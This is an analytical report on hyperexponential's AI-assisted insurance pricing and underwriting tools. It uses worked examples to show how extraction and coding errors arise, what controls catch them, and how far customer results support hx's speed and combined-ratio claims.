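| Testing, including a parallel run | 5 days | 5 days | 2.5 days |
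| Waiting for approval | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | 20 days | About 12 days | About 7.5 days |

In the middle column, coding is 120 times faster, but the whole project is only 1.7 times faster. Even with help on planning and testing, the project is about 2.7 times faster, and the wait for approval takes up 40% of the schedule. Saving twelve days on each model would still be very valuable to an insurer with dozens of them.

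Aviva's record is the closest thing to a real test of hx's AI tools, but it is largely inconclusive. Insurance Times (October 2023) reported that Aviva had built 20 models in nine months. That was before hx launched its AI tools. According to hx's announcements, Aviva had 23 live models in July 2025, when the agent test began, and still had 23 in December. If Aviva could build models in minutes, it didn't use the time to add more. But it may not have needed more, and improving existing models, a stated aim of the test, wouldn't change the count.

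### Reading a submission

The Ingestion Agent turns the broker's files into entries in the pricing model. hx's *Don't just ingest data, let it create profit for you* describes the steps. The agent discards empty rows, groups related records and corrects the format of dates and addresses. It then matches each item to a field in the model's schema, by name where it can and otherwise by meaning. For example, a column headed "reinstatement cost" should go into the value field. The agent also gives a confidence score, which can help the underwriter decide what to check. The underwriter previews and confirms the data before pricing the risk.

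The software can also find, cite and score passages in long documents that mention important risk factors, according to hx's *What could you do with 10x more pricing and underwriting power?* The hotel group's submission might include a surveyor's report with a remark on page 47 about kitchen wiring. A citation lets the underwriter go straight to that page to read the remark in context.

The agent adapts when an actuary changes the schema. If the actuary adds a field for sprinklers, hx says, the agent will detect it and map data to it without anyone rewriting the import. This makes it easier to collect extra facts, which was one of the obstacles to repricing old policies, but the agent can't recover a fact the broker never sent.

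Ben-David says that the agent cuts the time for complex lines of business from hours to "as little as five minutes". That is a best case, and it isn't clear whether it includes the underwriter's check. Brokers' files are hard for any software to handle. An hx executive promoting the first version of the tool told Reinsurance News that messy, unstructured data was still "a big unsolved problem" for the industry.

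### Choosing which submissions to quote

hx (2025) launched Triage, which it also calls Submission Ingestion and Triage, on 17 September. The product reads each submission, compares it with the insurer's appetite and ranks it against the others, so that underwriters don't have to work in order of arrival. Appetite here means the kinds of risk that the insurer wants, perhaps hotels worth up to £300m outside flood zones. Triage can also run the pricing model for a rough price within minutes, and the underwriter can use the same data for the final quote.

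If an insurer receives 1,000 submissions but only has time to quote the 300 ranked highest, the other 700 clients get no quote, even if the software doesn't mark them as rejected.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 are good risks, meaning an underwriter with unlimited time would want to insure them at the technical premium. The insurer wins 20% of the good risks it quotes, at an average premium of £50,000. In the last column, triage wrongly declines 5% of the good risks, or 10. All these numbers are invented.

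| | Order of arrival | Perfect triage | Triage that declines 5% of good risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks quoted | 60 | 200 | 190 |
| Other risks quoted | 240 | 100 | 110 |
| Good policies won | 12 | 40 | 38 |
| Premium from good policies | £600,000 | £2,000,000 | £1,900,000 |

The insurer loses two policies and £100,000 of premium because of the mistakes. At a 5% profit margin, that is £5,000 of planned profit, plus whatever those policies would have contributed to fixed costs. The insurer still wins more than three times as much good business as it would by working in order of arrival.

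An insurer loses the most business from a 5% error rate when good risks are scarce, and may lose none when underwriters' time is scarcer. If 400 of the submissions were good, triage would wrongly decline 20 and leave 380, but underwriters could quote only 300. All 300 quotes would go to good risks and win 60 policies, the same number as with perfect triage.

This assumes that the mistakes are random. If all ten wrongly declined risks come from one broker whose spreadsheets the software misreads, the broker may stop sending submissions, and the insurer will lose future business as well. The insurer would not easily notice, because nobody opens the declined submissions, whereas a mistakenly accepted one reaches an underwriter, who can turn it down. If a manager reviewed a random 100 of the 700 declined submissions, they would have about a one-in-five chance of finding none of the ten good risks.

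### From a broker's email to a quote

Risk assessment comes after triage. Camps describes a demonstration in which hx's tools researched a client, added data from outside suppliers, ran the pricing engines and showed the effect on the insurer's portfolio. The Underwriting Agent uses the insurer's own pricing model to connect this analysis to the quote. The underwriter reviews the results and sets the terms.

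Hyperoperator links the separate jobs together. For the hotel group's renewal, it would work roughly like this:

1. The underwriter forwards the broker's email, and hyperoperator extracts the hotels, values and claims.
2. It runs clearance, which usually means checking whether another broker has already submitted the same client.
3. It applies the insurer's appetite rules.
4. It runs the pricing model and prepares a file with the price, the relevant rules and any exceptions.
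5. It pauses for an underwriter or continues, depending on limits that the insurer has set.

Wilson gives the example of a renewal with minimal changes, which hyperoperator could take all the way to a quote without an underwriter if underwriters had already approved a standard rate change for that kind of policy. The hotel group's extra hotel raises its insured value by 10%. If the insurer treats any increase above 5% as a material change, hyperoperator stops for an underwriter's input, but with a 15% limit the quote could go out.

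hx's marketing describes this as "agentic, not autonomous", in *Agentic AI in insurance underwriting*, and says that the underwriter makes the calls that need judgement. For a straight-through renewal, people make their judgement in advance, when they write the rules, and nobody need look at the individual client. hx's *Agentic AI for Insurance* also mentions checks before anything "reaches the broker or binds", so some insurers may eventually let the agent put policies into force, although Wilson's example ends with a quote.

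At the July 2026 launch, hyperoperator triaged and priced a cyber submission in under three minutes, with no manual data entry. The demonstration shows that the steps can run together, but hx chose the submission, and one success can't show how often the agent would handle a typical week's email correctly.

Underwriters can also put questions to hyperoperator. One of Wilson's examples is what the insurer would have charged for a risk six months ago. The hotel group would have been charged £200,000 under the old hotel rate, compared with about £213,800 now. The pricing engine calculates both prices, and the agent saves the underwriter from finding the old model and setting up the run.

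### Steering the portfolio

Portfolio steering means changing rates or appetite in response to how the whole book of business is developing. hx's Portfolio Intelligence began with batch rating, which needs no AI. When it launched, Noel Sequeira told Insurance Times that better portfolio reports would follow, with more advanced analysis and optimisation "in the slightly longer run".

By 2026 hx was also describing ways for insurers to ask questions about their portfolios in plain English, such as where they have too much exposure to Californian earthquakes. Hyperoperator adds continuous monitoring for concentrations of exposure, unusual patterns and "adequacy drift", a gradual fall in the premiums charged relative to technical premiums. It warns the insurer, and someone such as the head of property decides whether to raise rates or stop insuring hotels in the affected area. This monitoring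 is part of the controlled rollout.

Suppose the insurer that already covers £90m of property on the flood plain has a limit of £150m there. Three underwriters are each about to insure a different £30m hotel on it. Each sees that one more hotel would bring the total to £120m, so all three go ahead, and the insurer ends up covering £180m. A system that tracks all three quotes can warn them before the insurer exceeds its limit.

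A simple rule that adds up the values would catch this too. A language model is more useful for investigating problems nobody wrote a rule for. For example, if hotels have become underpriced only in business from one broker, the model could read the underwriters' notes and suggest why.

### Which AI models does hx use?

hx doesn't name the language models behind its products. Santhirasenan, in *Going all the way*, writes that the company runs on "the same frontier models everyone else does", compares them and routes work between them. An undated job advertisement from Ben-David's team, *Senior AI Engineer*, lists OpenAI and Hugging Face, a library of downloadable models and tools, among the technologies it uses. Customers have some choice, since hx says they can use their own model, connect a preferred supplier or take the version that hx hosts. The company also says that one customer's data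 doesn't train anyone else's models.

Hyperexponential mentions "models trained extensively on hx Renew structures" in its description of the Actuarial Agent. That could mean the company has further trained an existing model, or only that it supplies documentation and example code with each request. The second approach would make it much easier to switch models.

Santhirasenan argues that the choice of model hardly matters because the leading models are broadly interchangeable. On hx's clients' tasks, Santhirasenan says, they are improving slowly or in some areas not at all, because their training data doesn't include insurers' private information. hx hasn't published the models' scores on these tasks, and the explanation is only partly convincing. A model can use private information supplied with a task without being trained on it, and hx's own agents depend on this.

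The argument also draws on a test by the software company LangChain, which raised a coding agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5% by improving the software around the model while keeping the model the same. This is good evidence that the surrounding software matters, at least for coding. It doesn't show that a better model would add little, and hx has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the surrounding software. An insurer that can choose its own model could check by running the same hundred old submissions through two models and comparing the results.

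## How does an insurer check and control AI-assisted pricing?

Hyperexponential (hx) does the final arithmetic with fixed code, so AI mistakes mostly enter through the facts the code receives or through the code itself. These mistakes rarely stop the software from running, so the hotel group will get a price even if the system misreads its submission.

### A misread submission

Suppose the software reads the group's £200m of property as £20m. The calculation becomes:

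exposure estimate = £20m × 0.06% = £12,000

expected loss = 0.25 × £160,000 + 0.75 × £12,000 = £49,000

technical premium = £49,000 / 0.65 = about £75,400

The correct premium was £200,000. The insured value has fallen by 90%, but the premium has fallen by only 62%, to £75,400, because the group's own claims record keeps it higher. If the insurer charges £75,400, it should expect to lose about £77,000 a year, assuming expenses stay at 30% of premium.

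This does not show up in the price per pound of cover, which rises from 0.100% to 0.377%. The hotel group therefore looks expensive, and a rule that blocks suspiciously cheap quotes would let its quote through.

Other simple checks work better, but the right ones depend on the cause of the error. A slipped decimal point might make every hotel's value ten times too small. Or the software might read only the first sheet of a workbook, which lists £20m of hotels and 100 of the group's 1,000 bedrooms.

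| Check | Every value ten times too small | Most hotels missing |
|---|---|---|
| Do the hotels add up to the total at the top of the schedule? | Misses it if the total shrinks too | Catches it: £20m against £200m |
| Is the value per bedroom reasonable? | Catches it: £20,000 instead of £200,000 | Misses it: still £200,000 |
| Does the total match the broker's email or last year's policy? | Catches it | Catches it |
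| Are the experience and exposure estimates far apart? | Catches it: a ratio of 13.3 instead of 1.3 | Catches it: a ratio of 13.3 instead of 1.3 |

An actuary can add the last check to the pricing model in one line, though it won't help with a client that has had no claims. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) recommends the first check for public accounts, where columns must add up to reported totals. Units are another common source of error. *DTBench* (2026), a test of turning documents into tables, gives the example of a figure stated in thousands that belongs in a column of dollars. If the same mistake turned the hotel group's £200m into £200,000, the premium would be about £61,700, which is still a plausible amount.

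hx's *What is AI Submission Ingestion for Insurance?* advises insurers to send fields with low confidence scores to an underwriter before pricing, and to set escalation rules for fields that strongly affect the price. Insured value is one such field, so someone should check it even when its confidence score is high.

Nobody can check every field on a large account. FurtherAI, another vendor, estimates that a schedule of 500 locations contains roughly 30,000 values. In *Underwriting Summary Accuracy*, it reports that its software got over 95% of fields right on complex property schedules at one insurer, rising to 97% within six months. At 97% accuracy, about 900 of the 30,000 values would be wrong. Most of these errors might be trivial, such as a misspelled street, so an insurer should measure accuracy separately for the fields that affect the price.

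### A plausible line of code

An AI agent converting the hotel spreadsheet might write the last step as `expected * (1 + EXPENSES + PROFIT)`. This plausible-looking formula adds 35% to the expected loss, when expenses and profit should be 35% of the premium. It prices the hotel group's policy at £175,500, so the insurer should expect to lose about £7,000 instead of earning £10,000. Every other policy priced with the model is also 12% too cheap.

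Comparing the new model with the old spreadsheet would expose this mistake at once. A completely new model has no earlier results to compare with, and if the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same mistake into the expected answers. The actuary should therefore work out a few cases independently.

If the error gets through, it may take a long time to show up in claims. The hotel group's expected loss ratio would be 74% instead of 65%, but one kitchen fire can move a year's results much further than that. D'Alançon (2026), chief operating officer of hx's partner Akur8, warns in *Building AI that actuaries can trust* that an actuarial modelling error can take years to appear in losses and even longer to trace.

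Two actuaries, Igor Nikitin and Jose Sanchez, tested AI coding on a pension model and described the results in a bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026). Sanchez added a death benefit in six hours by ordinary methods, using AI only to complete lines of code. The next day, Sanchez tried to have AI write the same change and needed eight hours, despite already knowing the answer. The AI's calculations were often "almost right", which made them tiring to review. This was one person doing one task, and coding agents have improved since, but reviewers will still face the same kind of error.

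### Good risks turned away

Triage mistakes are harder to find because a declined client produces no claims and no loss ratio. If the software reads £40m of hotels as £400m, the submission appears to exceed a £300m appetite limit and nobody prices it.

hx's *Underwriting Governance* says that the platform logs each triage decision with the rules in force at the time. A manager can use the log to compare decline rates by broker and to choose files for review. In the previous section's example, a random 100 of the 700 declined submissions had about a one-in-five chance of including none of the ten good ones. Suppose instead that ten brokers sent the 700, and that all ten mistakes are among 40 files from one broker. Reviewing ten files from each broker takes the same effort, but the chance of missing every mistake falls to about 4%. The reviewer has to open the broker's original documents, since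 the extracted data will show £400m.

hx applies the same rules to triage, pricing and referrals, according to hx's *Underwriting & Decisioning Platform*. This prevents the triage team from working to an old appetite. It also means that an actuary who types £30m for £300m has changed the limit everywhere.

### Underwriters who stop checking

After fifty good recommendations, an underwriter may approve the next one without opening the submission. In *The autonomy decision*, Ben-David (2026) suggests tracking how often underwriters override the agents and looking for patterns. This is useful, but a 1% override rate could mean either that the agent is nearly always right or that underwriters aren't checking its recommendations.

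A manager could test whether underwriters catch errors by planting some. They might put 20 altered submissions among a month's real ones, including one for a hotel group with a zero missing from a figure, and count how many the underwriters catch before any quote goes out. A later bulletin from the SOA Research Institute (2026) recommends "stop rules" that define what triggers extra review, a rollback or limits on a tool. An insurer could decide in advance to suspend automatic quotes if underwriters miss more than two of the 20.

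Ben-David also says that overrides feed back into the system to improve it. The insurer therefore needs to separate overrides that correct a price from those that are concessions to a broker. An underwriter who takes 5% off to please a broker hasn't found a mistake in the price, and an agent that learns from the discount will start offering it without being asked.

### What hx's controls catch

hx describes version histories, audit trails and regression tests before an update goes live. hx's *The risk of poor governance in insurance pricing and underwriting* adds permissions that depend on a person's role. Together with the separate test and live versions of each model, and the approval limits described earlier, these cover much of what spreadsheets lack.

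| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Which release introduced a wrong formula, and who wrote it | A wrong formula that nobody has questioned |
| Audit trail | Where the £20m came from, once someone asks | The misreading itself, which it stores like any other input |
| Separate testing before release | Prices that change when they shouldn't | Errors in a new model, or errors the tests share |
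| Permissions | Edits by people without authority | Mistakes by people who have it |
| Human approval | Strange prices, if the reviewer goes back to the documents | Files that never reach the reviewer |

The last gap matters because approval limits often depend on the same data as the price. If the head of property must approve any group worth over £100m, the £20m misreading means the hotel group skips that approval. A more reliable limit would also use a figure from another source, such as last year's insured value.

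An audit trail can make errors much easier to correct, though it doesn't prevent them. If an actuary discovers the 35% mistake in March, the insurer can use it to list every quote priced with that version since January.

hx's descriptions of peer review are inconsistent. hx lists it among the platform's built-in controls on a product page, while the article on poor governance says that peer-review workflows are "not out the box features" and that customers can build them. Insurers should ask which steps come ready-made, as a missing approval step could let one person write and release a model alone.

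hx also has SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certificates. These concern the security and handling of data, and an auditor can award both without ever checking a premium.

### Published tests of AI underwriting

The tests below show which kinds of cases are difficult, but none of them covers hx. No independent test of its agents' accuracy appears to have been published.

Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, tested three systems on 635 invented applications for small-business insurance. Each system had to accept, reject or refer the applicant under a fictional underwriting guide. One system used a single prompt, one also retrieved relevant passages from the guide, and one was an agent that looked for missing facts and reviewed its own decisions. These are the shares they got right using OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

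| Type of application | Single prompt | With retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Plainly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several facts combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact unavailable | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The agent's biggest advantage was recognising when it lacked enough information. Even so, it accepted or rejected 20 of the 127 applicants it should have referred to a person. It also misjudged 23 of the 127 applicants who clearly broke the rules, slightly more than the single prompt did.

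AI models can also be inconsistent. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, gave 13 models 300 tasks designed with professional underwriters. The models had to search databases and question a simulated underwriter who revealed facts gradually. Scores ranged from 30% to about 90%. When the researchers ran the tasks up to four times and required a correct answer every time, the scores of two leading models fell by roughly 20%. Models also did worse when the answer depended on the fictional insurer's own unusual rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly all of the least surprising answers right but 66% of the most surprising ones, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 92% to 88%. This is some evidence against the hx chief executive's view that the choice of model hardly matters.

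A second AI can catch some of the first one's mistakes. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) used one agent to recommend a decision and another to challenge it. On 500 commercial cases, the challenger raised accuracy from 92% to 96% and cut the number of risks wrongly recommended for insurance from 18 to 5, but the median time per case rose from 15 minutes to 20. Both agents used the same model, so they could miss the same errors.

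Fixed rules are another safeguard. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, put ordinary code between the agents and the pricing step to enforce such rules. The code stopped all six submissions that broke a firm rule, while a single prompt missed one and quoted $5,200 for a courier whose driver had three serious violations. But the test used only 20 invented cases, and the whole system decided 14 correctly, compared with 15 for the single prompt. The rules also relied on facts extracted by a language model. For example, one rule stops any property worth over $10m, so a $20m hotel misread as $2m would have passed.

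Newer models outperform the ones used in these experiments, so today's scores would probably be higher. An insurer can get more relevant figures by running hx on its own old submissions. The sample needs to be large, because even if the software makes no serious mistakes on 200 files, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 a year for an insurer that receives 10,000 submissions.

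### Rules, and who answers for a wrong price

The EU's AI Act applies many of its strictest duties only to "high-risk" uses. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists insurance as high-risk only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for individual people in life and health insurance. Pricing the hotel group's property policy falls outside that category.

Many US states require insurers to file commercial rates with the regulator, and some require approval for certain rates before insurers use them. Exemptions are common for large businesses and for surplus lines, which are policies from insurers not licensed in the state. Where approval is required, an insurer could wait weeks to charge the new hotel rate of 0.066%, even if an actuary made the change in an afternoon.

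The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Individual states can issue it as guidance. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI, including vendors' tools, and decisions made with AI must meet the same insurance laws as decisions made without it. hx points out that New York's Circular Letter No. 7 also covers vendors' tools.

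Britain applies its general insurance rules to AI. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS2/21, insurers remain responsible for work they outsource. The regulator's better-known statement on model risk, SS1/23, is for banks. Lloyd's assesses the firms that manage its syndicates against its own principles, which cover underwriting and governance.

hx's *Underwriting Platform* promises that insurers can "meet Lloyd's, Solvency II, and NAIC governance requirements" with built-in controls. The software can supply records and enforce approvals, but the insurer still has to set sensible limits and act on what the records show.

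Actuaries must also follow professional standards. Under ASOP No. 56, the American standard on modelling, they should understand the models they use, including those that others built, and check that the models suit their purpose. Britain's TAS 100 similarly requires models to be fit for purpose and properly tested. An actuary who releases the 35% mistake remains responsible for it, even though an agent wrote it.

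The insurer is normally bound by the price it agreed. If the broker correctly stated £200m and the insurer's software read it as £20m, the client has met its duty under Britain's Insurance Act 2015 to make a fair presentation of the risk. After a fire, the insurer would generally have to pay the claim even though it had charged only £75,400. It could try to recover money from hx, but that would depend on their contract and on whether the fault lay in hx's software or the insurer's own model. The amount might also be limited, because software suppliers commonly cap their liability.

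## Who uses the platform, and what results have been reported?

Hyperexponential (hx) says that more than 50 commercial insurers use its platform. Most of the public evidence about their results comes from six case studies that hx published between January 2023 and July 2024, before it launched any AI tools.

### The customers

hx's *Customer Stories* displays 26 logos. They include household names, but most belong to specialist firms in the London market. Some customers are underwriting agencies, which price and sell policies on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk.

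| Type | Examples | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Large insurers | Aviva, HDI, Markel, Sompo | Aviva had 23 live models in one division in 2025 |
| Lloyd's and specialty insurers | Antares, Beazley, Bowhead, Canopius, Convex | Antares planned eight models in 2023 |
| Reinsurers | Conduit Re, SCOR | Conduit Re priced about 85% of its business on hx in 2023 |
| Underwriting agencies | DUAL, Novacore, Optio | Praise from executives at Novacore and Optio, without figures |

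The logos aren't a complete list. They don't include SCOR, whose chief actuary calls hx Renew "a big step forward from spreadsheet models" in hx's data sheet on Guidewire's marketplace.

Readers can also infer from a logo that a customer has bought more than it has. One of the 26 logos belongs to Cincinnati Global Underwriting. Cincinnati Financial's *2025 10-K* lists that business as a separate subsidiary from The Cincinnati Insurance Company, the group's main insurer, which sells through agents in 46 American states. Another logo belongs to Bowhead, an American liability insurer. *Bowhead Specialty adopts Kalepa's AI-driven Copilot for enhanced underwriting* (Musselwhite, 2024) reported that Bowhead adopted a rival vendor's AI tool for choosing risks in May 2024. An insurer can use one product to choose risks and another to price them, but the logo doesn't show which product Bowhead uses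 for which task.

hx doesn't appear to have published a measured result from an American customer. On hx's home page, Markel's chief underwriting officer says that hx lets its teams design their own complex models and adapt them quickly, and Novacore's chief executive says that the agency runs its insurance and reinsurance business on it. Neither gives a number. All six case studies are about firms in London or Bermuda. Results there may not carry over, because an American insurer that has to file its rates with a state regulator may save less time by building a model faster.

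Outside hx's own publicity, customers have said little about their results. Insurance Journal (2023) covered Conduit Re's use of the platform but attributed the main figure to hx. An investor in hx, a16z, quotes an unnamed customer who cut a two-hour task to 15 seconds, but doesn't say what the task was.

### Replacing spreadsheets at Aviva and Antares

Aviva's Global Corporate and Specialty division insures businesses with turnover above £250m or complex needs. It used to price their policies with 20 separate Excel tools. hx's *Pricing decision intelligence platform hx Renew cuts build time by 75%* (2023) reports that underwriters spent 20 to 30 minutes just opening the software and downloading data, and that actuaries spent too much time on bugs. Aviva considered building its own replacement but decided it would take too long.

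After a design phase with hx, Aviva's team rebuilt the tools in Python and connected them to the systems its underwriters already used. They wrote some components once and shared them between models. Not all the actuaries knew Python, so hx trained them. The 20 models took nine months.

Creating a new policy then took under ten minutes on average, compared with up to an hour before. The earlier figure is a maximum, so the typical saving was probably less than 50 minutes. Much of the saving may have come from no longer waiting for Excel, so an insurer whose spreadsheets open in seconds would probably save less.

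hx also reports a 75% saving at Aviva, but is inconsistent about what fell. In the title of hx's *Aviva GCS built 20 pricing models in nine months*, it is the time to create a policy. In the text, it is the time to build "certain models". The second is more likely, since going from an hour to ten minutes would be a cut of 83%. Shared components could explain a saving of that size, since reusing one costs almost nothing. hx doesn't say how many models saved 75%, or how long they would have taken in Excel.

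Antares, a specialist insurer, started with Excel models that had no common structure. Staff had to extract the data by hand and clean it before they could review a portfolio. hx's *Antares cut model build time by 75% and eliminated underwriting admin burden* reports that the team was using hx within five days of the project's start and released its first model within 32 days. hx trained four people, and Antares planned to build eight models over the following seven months.

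George Murphy, Antares's pricing manager, told hx that changing a model used to take two to four weeks and now takes less than one. This is some of the better evidence for hx because a named customer compares the same task before and after. But hx wrote the case study after only 100 days of use, when Antares can't have changed many models, and Murphy doesn't say how many changes the comparison covers.

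hx's headline for Antares is a 75% drop in "model build time". A summary on a case-study website, *Antares achieves faster pricing, risk analysis, and underwriting with hyperexponential*, describes a fourfold cut in the time to *adjust* a model. hx therefore seems to have taken the top of Murphy's range, four weeks down to one, and applied it to a different task. Starting from two weeks, the cut would be about 50%.

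hx also reports that Antares saved time equivalent to one full-time employee. Other benefits were still hopes. Antares wanted to match customers that had saved up to a year of underwriters' time on each line of business. Murphy also told hx that every policy took a similar time to price, whatever its value, and hoped that the software would help underwriters to concentrate on the ones that mattered. hx's list of customer stories has no later one on Antares, so it isn't clear whether the team finished the eight models on time.

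### Starting without spreadsheets at Conduit Re

Conduit Re is a Bermuda reinsurer that opened in December 2020 after its parent company raised about $1.1 billion on the London Stock Exchange. It had no old models to convert, and from the start it wanted to avoid retyping data. According to hx (2023), Conduit chose hx partly because hx had ready-made links to other products Conduit was considering. Some of the suppliers of those products had gone through the same Lloyd's start-up programme as hx.

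Conduit connected hx to its policy administration system and the software that tracks its exposure to catastrophes. According to hx's *Conduit Re unlocked data-driven pricing decisions and workflow efficiencies with hx*, this meant underwriters no longer had to retype data. Staff use the stored prices to report rate changes for each class of business and to set benchmark loss ratios.

By September 2023, Conduit was pricing about 85% of its business on the platform. hx doesn't say whether this is a share of premium or of contracts. If it is premium, that is roughly $790m of the $931m Conduit wrote that year. The figure is strong evidence of heavy use, and better evidence than is available for most of the other customers hx lists. It can't show that the platform improved anything, because Conduit has never worked without it.

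### From $22 billion to $75 billion of premium

hx regularly publishes the total premium that its customers handle with the software. The figure has more than tripled in three years, but the wording has changed too. The two undated figures below are in order of size, which is probably also the order in which hx published them.

| Date | Premium a year | hx's wording | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
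| Autumn 2023 | $22bn | Insurers "write over $22bn of premium annually in hx Renew" | Not given |
| Undated | $37bn | "Leading global insurers trust us to write in GWP each year" | Not given |
| Undated | $45bn | "GWP contracted through hx Renew annually" | 30+ |
| 2025 | $60bn | "GWP contracted on the hx platform annually" | 50+ |
| Late 2026 | $75bn | "underwriting decisions across $75bn+ in annual commercial P&C premium" | 50+ |

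Gross written premium (GWP) is the total premium on the policies an insurer writes, before it pays for reinsurance. "Contracted" could mean premium on policies that insurers have sold through hx, or premium covered by their contracts with hx, including lines they haven't moved to hx yet. hx's *hx for technology teams* gives both $60bn "contracted" and more than $50bn "processed", which suggests that hx distinguishes between them. "Decisions across" is even vaguer and might include policies that hx helped to triage but didn't price.

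In its filing of 27 October 2026 on the acquisition, Guidewire gave the latest figure, saying hx had powered decisions on more than $75bn of annual premium, according to secwatch.observer's *Guidewire to acquire hyperexponential for $1.7B cash, up to $400M contingent* (2026).

The hotel group pays its £200,000 premium to the insurer, and hx earns only the fees it charges the insurer. The total premium doesn't measure improvement, because a policy adds to it whether the policy is priced well or badly.

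The total can also grow without anyone using hx more. Conduit's premium rose by a third between 2023 and 2025, from $931m to $1,243m. If Conduit still prices 85% of its business on hx, its contribution to the total has also grown by a third. The total may also count some premium twice. Suppose the hotel group's insurer passes half the risk to a reinsurer for £100,000, and both companies price on hx. The total could then include £300,000 for a client that paid £200,000.

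### Are models ten times faster to build, and quotes twice as fast?

hx's data sheet promises model builds "up to 10x" faster. The 75% savings in the Aviva and Antares case studies would make builds four times faster. If a model used to take 20 working days, that means five days instead of two. The data sheet also describes a customer, evidently Aviva, that built its first model within two days. But Aviva's full programme averaged one live model every two weeks, so the first was probably a simple one or an early draft.

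The claim that hx halves the time to complete a sale is harder to test because hx applies it to three different periods. In the data sheet, hx claims a 50% cut in "quote-to-bind time" and also in the time from submission to bind. On its complex risk page, it claims "50% faster submission to quote time".

The difference matters. Suppose the hotel group's insurer takes four days to produce a quote, and the client takes another six to accept it:

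| Period that hx halves | Before | After | Whole sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission to quote | 4 days | 2 days | 8 days |
| Quote to bind | 6 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| Submission to bind | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |

The insurer mostly controls the first period, so halving it is quite believable, especially if an underwriter currently waits half an hour for a spreadsheet. During the second, the client may be comparing rival quotes or waiting for a board meeting. If the broker asks for a different deductible, software can help by letting the underwriter reprice the policy at once, but it can't shorten the wait for that meeting.

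### What would 3 to 6 points be worth?

The most valuable claim is that hx improves an insurer's combined ratio by 3 to 6 percentage points. Take an insurer with £500m of annual premium and a combined ratio of 95%:

| | Now | 3 points better | 6 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Claims and expenses | £475m | £460m | £445m |
| Underwriting profit | £25m | £40m | £55m |

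The insurer would gain £15m to £30m a year, which would justify almost any plausible software fee. At the top of that range, its profit would more than double.

The data sheet labels the 3–6% figure for combined ratios a "targeted improvement", but other descriptions omit that qualification. hx for underwriters promises to "unlock 3–6% combined ratio improvements", and the product description on the software review site G2 says that insurers "can improve" their ratios by that much. hx hasn't published a customer's before-and-after results or explained how it arrived at the range.

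hx's claims about the loss ratio are smaller. It has advertised improvements of 1 to 2 points and, more recently, 2 to 3. If claims costs supply 2 to 3 of the 3 to 6 points, expenses have to supply the other 1 to 3. On £500m of premium that is £5m to £15m, or the cost of 50 to 150 employees at £100,000 each. Conduit wrote nearly twice as much premium in 2025, about £920m, with a total staff of 68. An insurer could still lower its expense ratio by writing much more business with the same team, which hx also promises, but it would have to find enough good business at adequate prices.

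### Why an insurer's results can't settle it

Conduit has always used hx, and its results have varied by far more than 6 points. The table combines figures from Conduit Holdings' *Key Performance Indicators* and *Underwriting Report* with those from an earlier release carried by FinancialReports, *Earnings Release* (2025). The discounted ratio counts future claims payments at less than their full amount because the insurer can invest the money until it pays the claims.

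| Year | Combined ratio, discounted | Combined ratio, undiscounted | Property prices (2021 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 103.0% | – | 107 |
| 2023 | 72.1% | 81.9% | 139 |
| 2024 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 143 |
| 2025 | 89.1% | 101.5% | 136 |

Results improved by 31 points from 2022 to 2023, then worsened by 17 points from 2023 to 2025. Neither change can be attributed to hx without accounting for everything else that changed.

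Market prices changed a great deal. Conduit's index of property prices adjusts for changes in risk and claims inflation, so a rise means more premium for the same expected claims. A rise in the index from 100 to 139 would reduce a 65% loss ratio to 47% without any improvement in underwriting. In 2025, prices across Conduit's whole portfolio fell by 3%, which would raise a 65% loss ratio to 67%, enough to cancel the smaller of hx's claimed gains. Other specialty insurers felt the same pressure. In an analysis for S&P Global, Dyson and Shaikh (2026) found that five of the groups managing Lloyd's syndicates had combined ratios above 100% in 2025, up from one the year before.

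Catastrophes can have an even larger effect. The California wildfires of January 2025 added 15.3 points to Conduit's undiscounted ratio, according to Conduit Holdings' *Preliminary results 2025*. With a better pricing model, Conduit might have charged more for wildfire risk or taken on less of it, but one fire season is too little evidence to judge whether the price was right.

Early loss ratios are also largely estimates, because some claims take years to arrive. In 2025, Conduit lowered its estimates for claims from earlier years by $14.1m, which improved its 2025 discounted ratio by about 1.8 points. Conduit says it bases its estimates partly on the loss ratios it expected when it priced the business. An overoptimistic pricing model can therefore make both the insurer's early accounts and hx's live reports look too good.

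Insurers often make other changes when they buy new software. Aviva, for example, improved its models while moving them out of Excel. If its results later improved, part of the gain would come from the actuaries' new rates, which they could have entered in the old spreadsheets.

### A comparison that could measure the effect

An insurer can test the speed claims in a few months by recording when each submission arrives, when the quote goes out and when the client accepts, then comparing lines that have moved to hx with similar ones that haven't.

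Testing the platform's effect on profit would take longer. An insurer with 20 lines of business could choose ten at random to move to the platform first, because managers might pick the lines with the best data or the keenest underwriters. Actuaries should review the rates for all 20 lines, so that the test measures the effect of the software and not of the review. The insurer would then compare the two groups' loss ratios over the same years, leaving out major catastrophes.

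One insurer probably has too little data to measure an improvement in its loss ratio reliably. Suppose that a line's loss ratio still varies by about 15 points from year to year (one standard deviation) after the insurer adjusts for catastrophes and market prices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, the insurer would need about 390 annual results in each group. Ten lines would take 39 years to produce that many. Detecting a 6-point improvement would take about 100 results in each group, or ten years.

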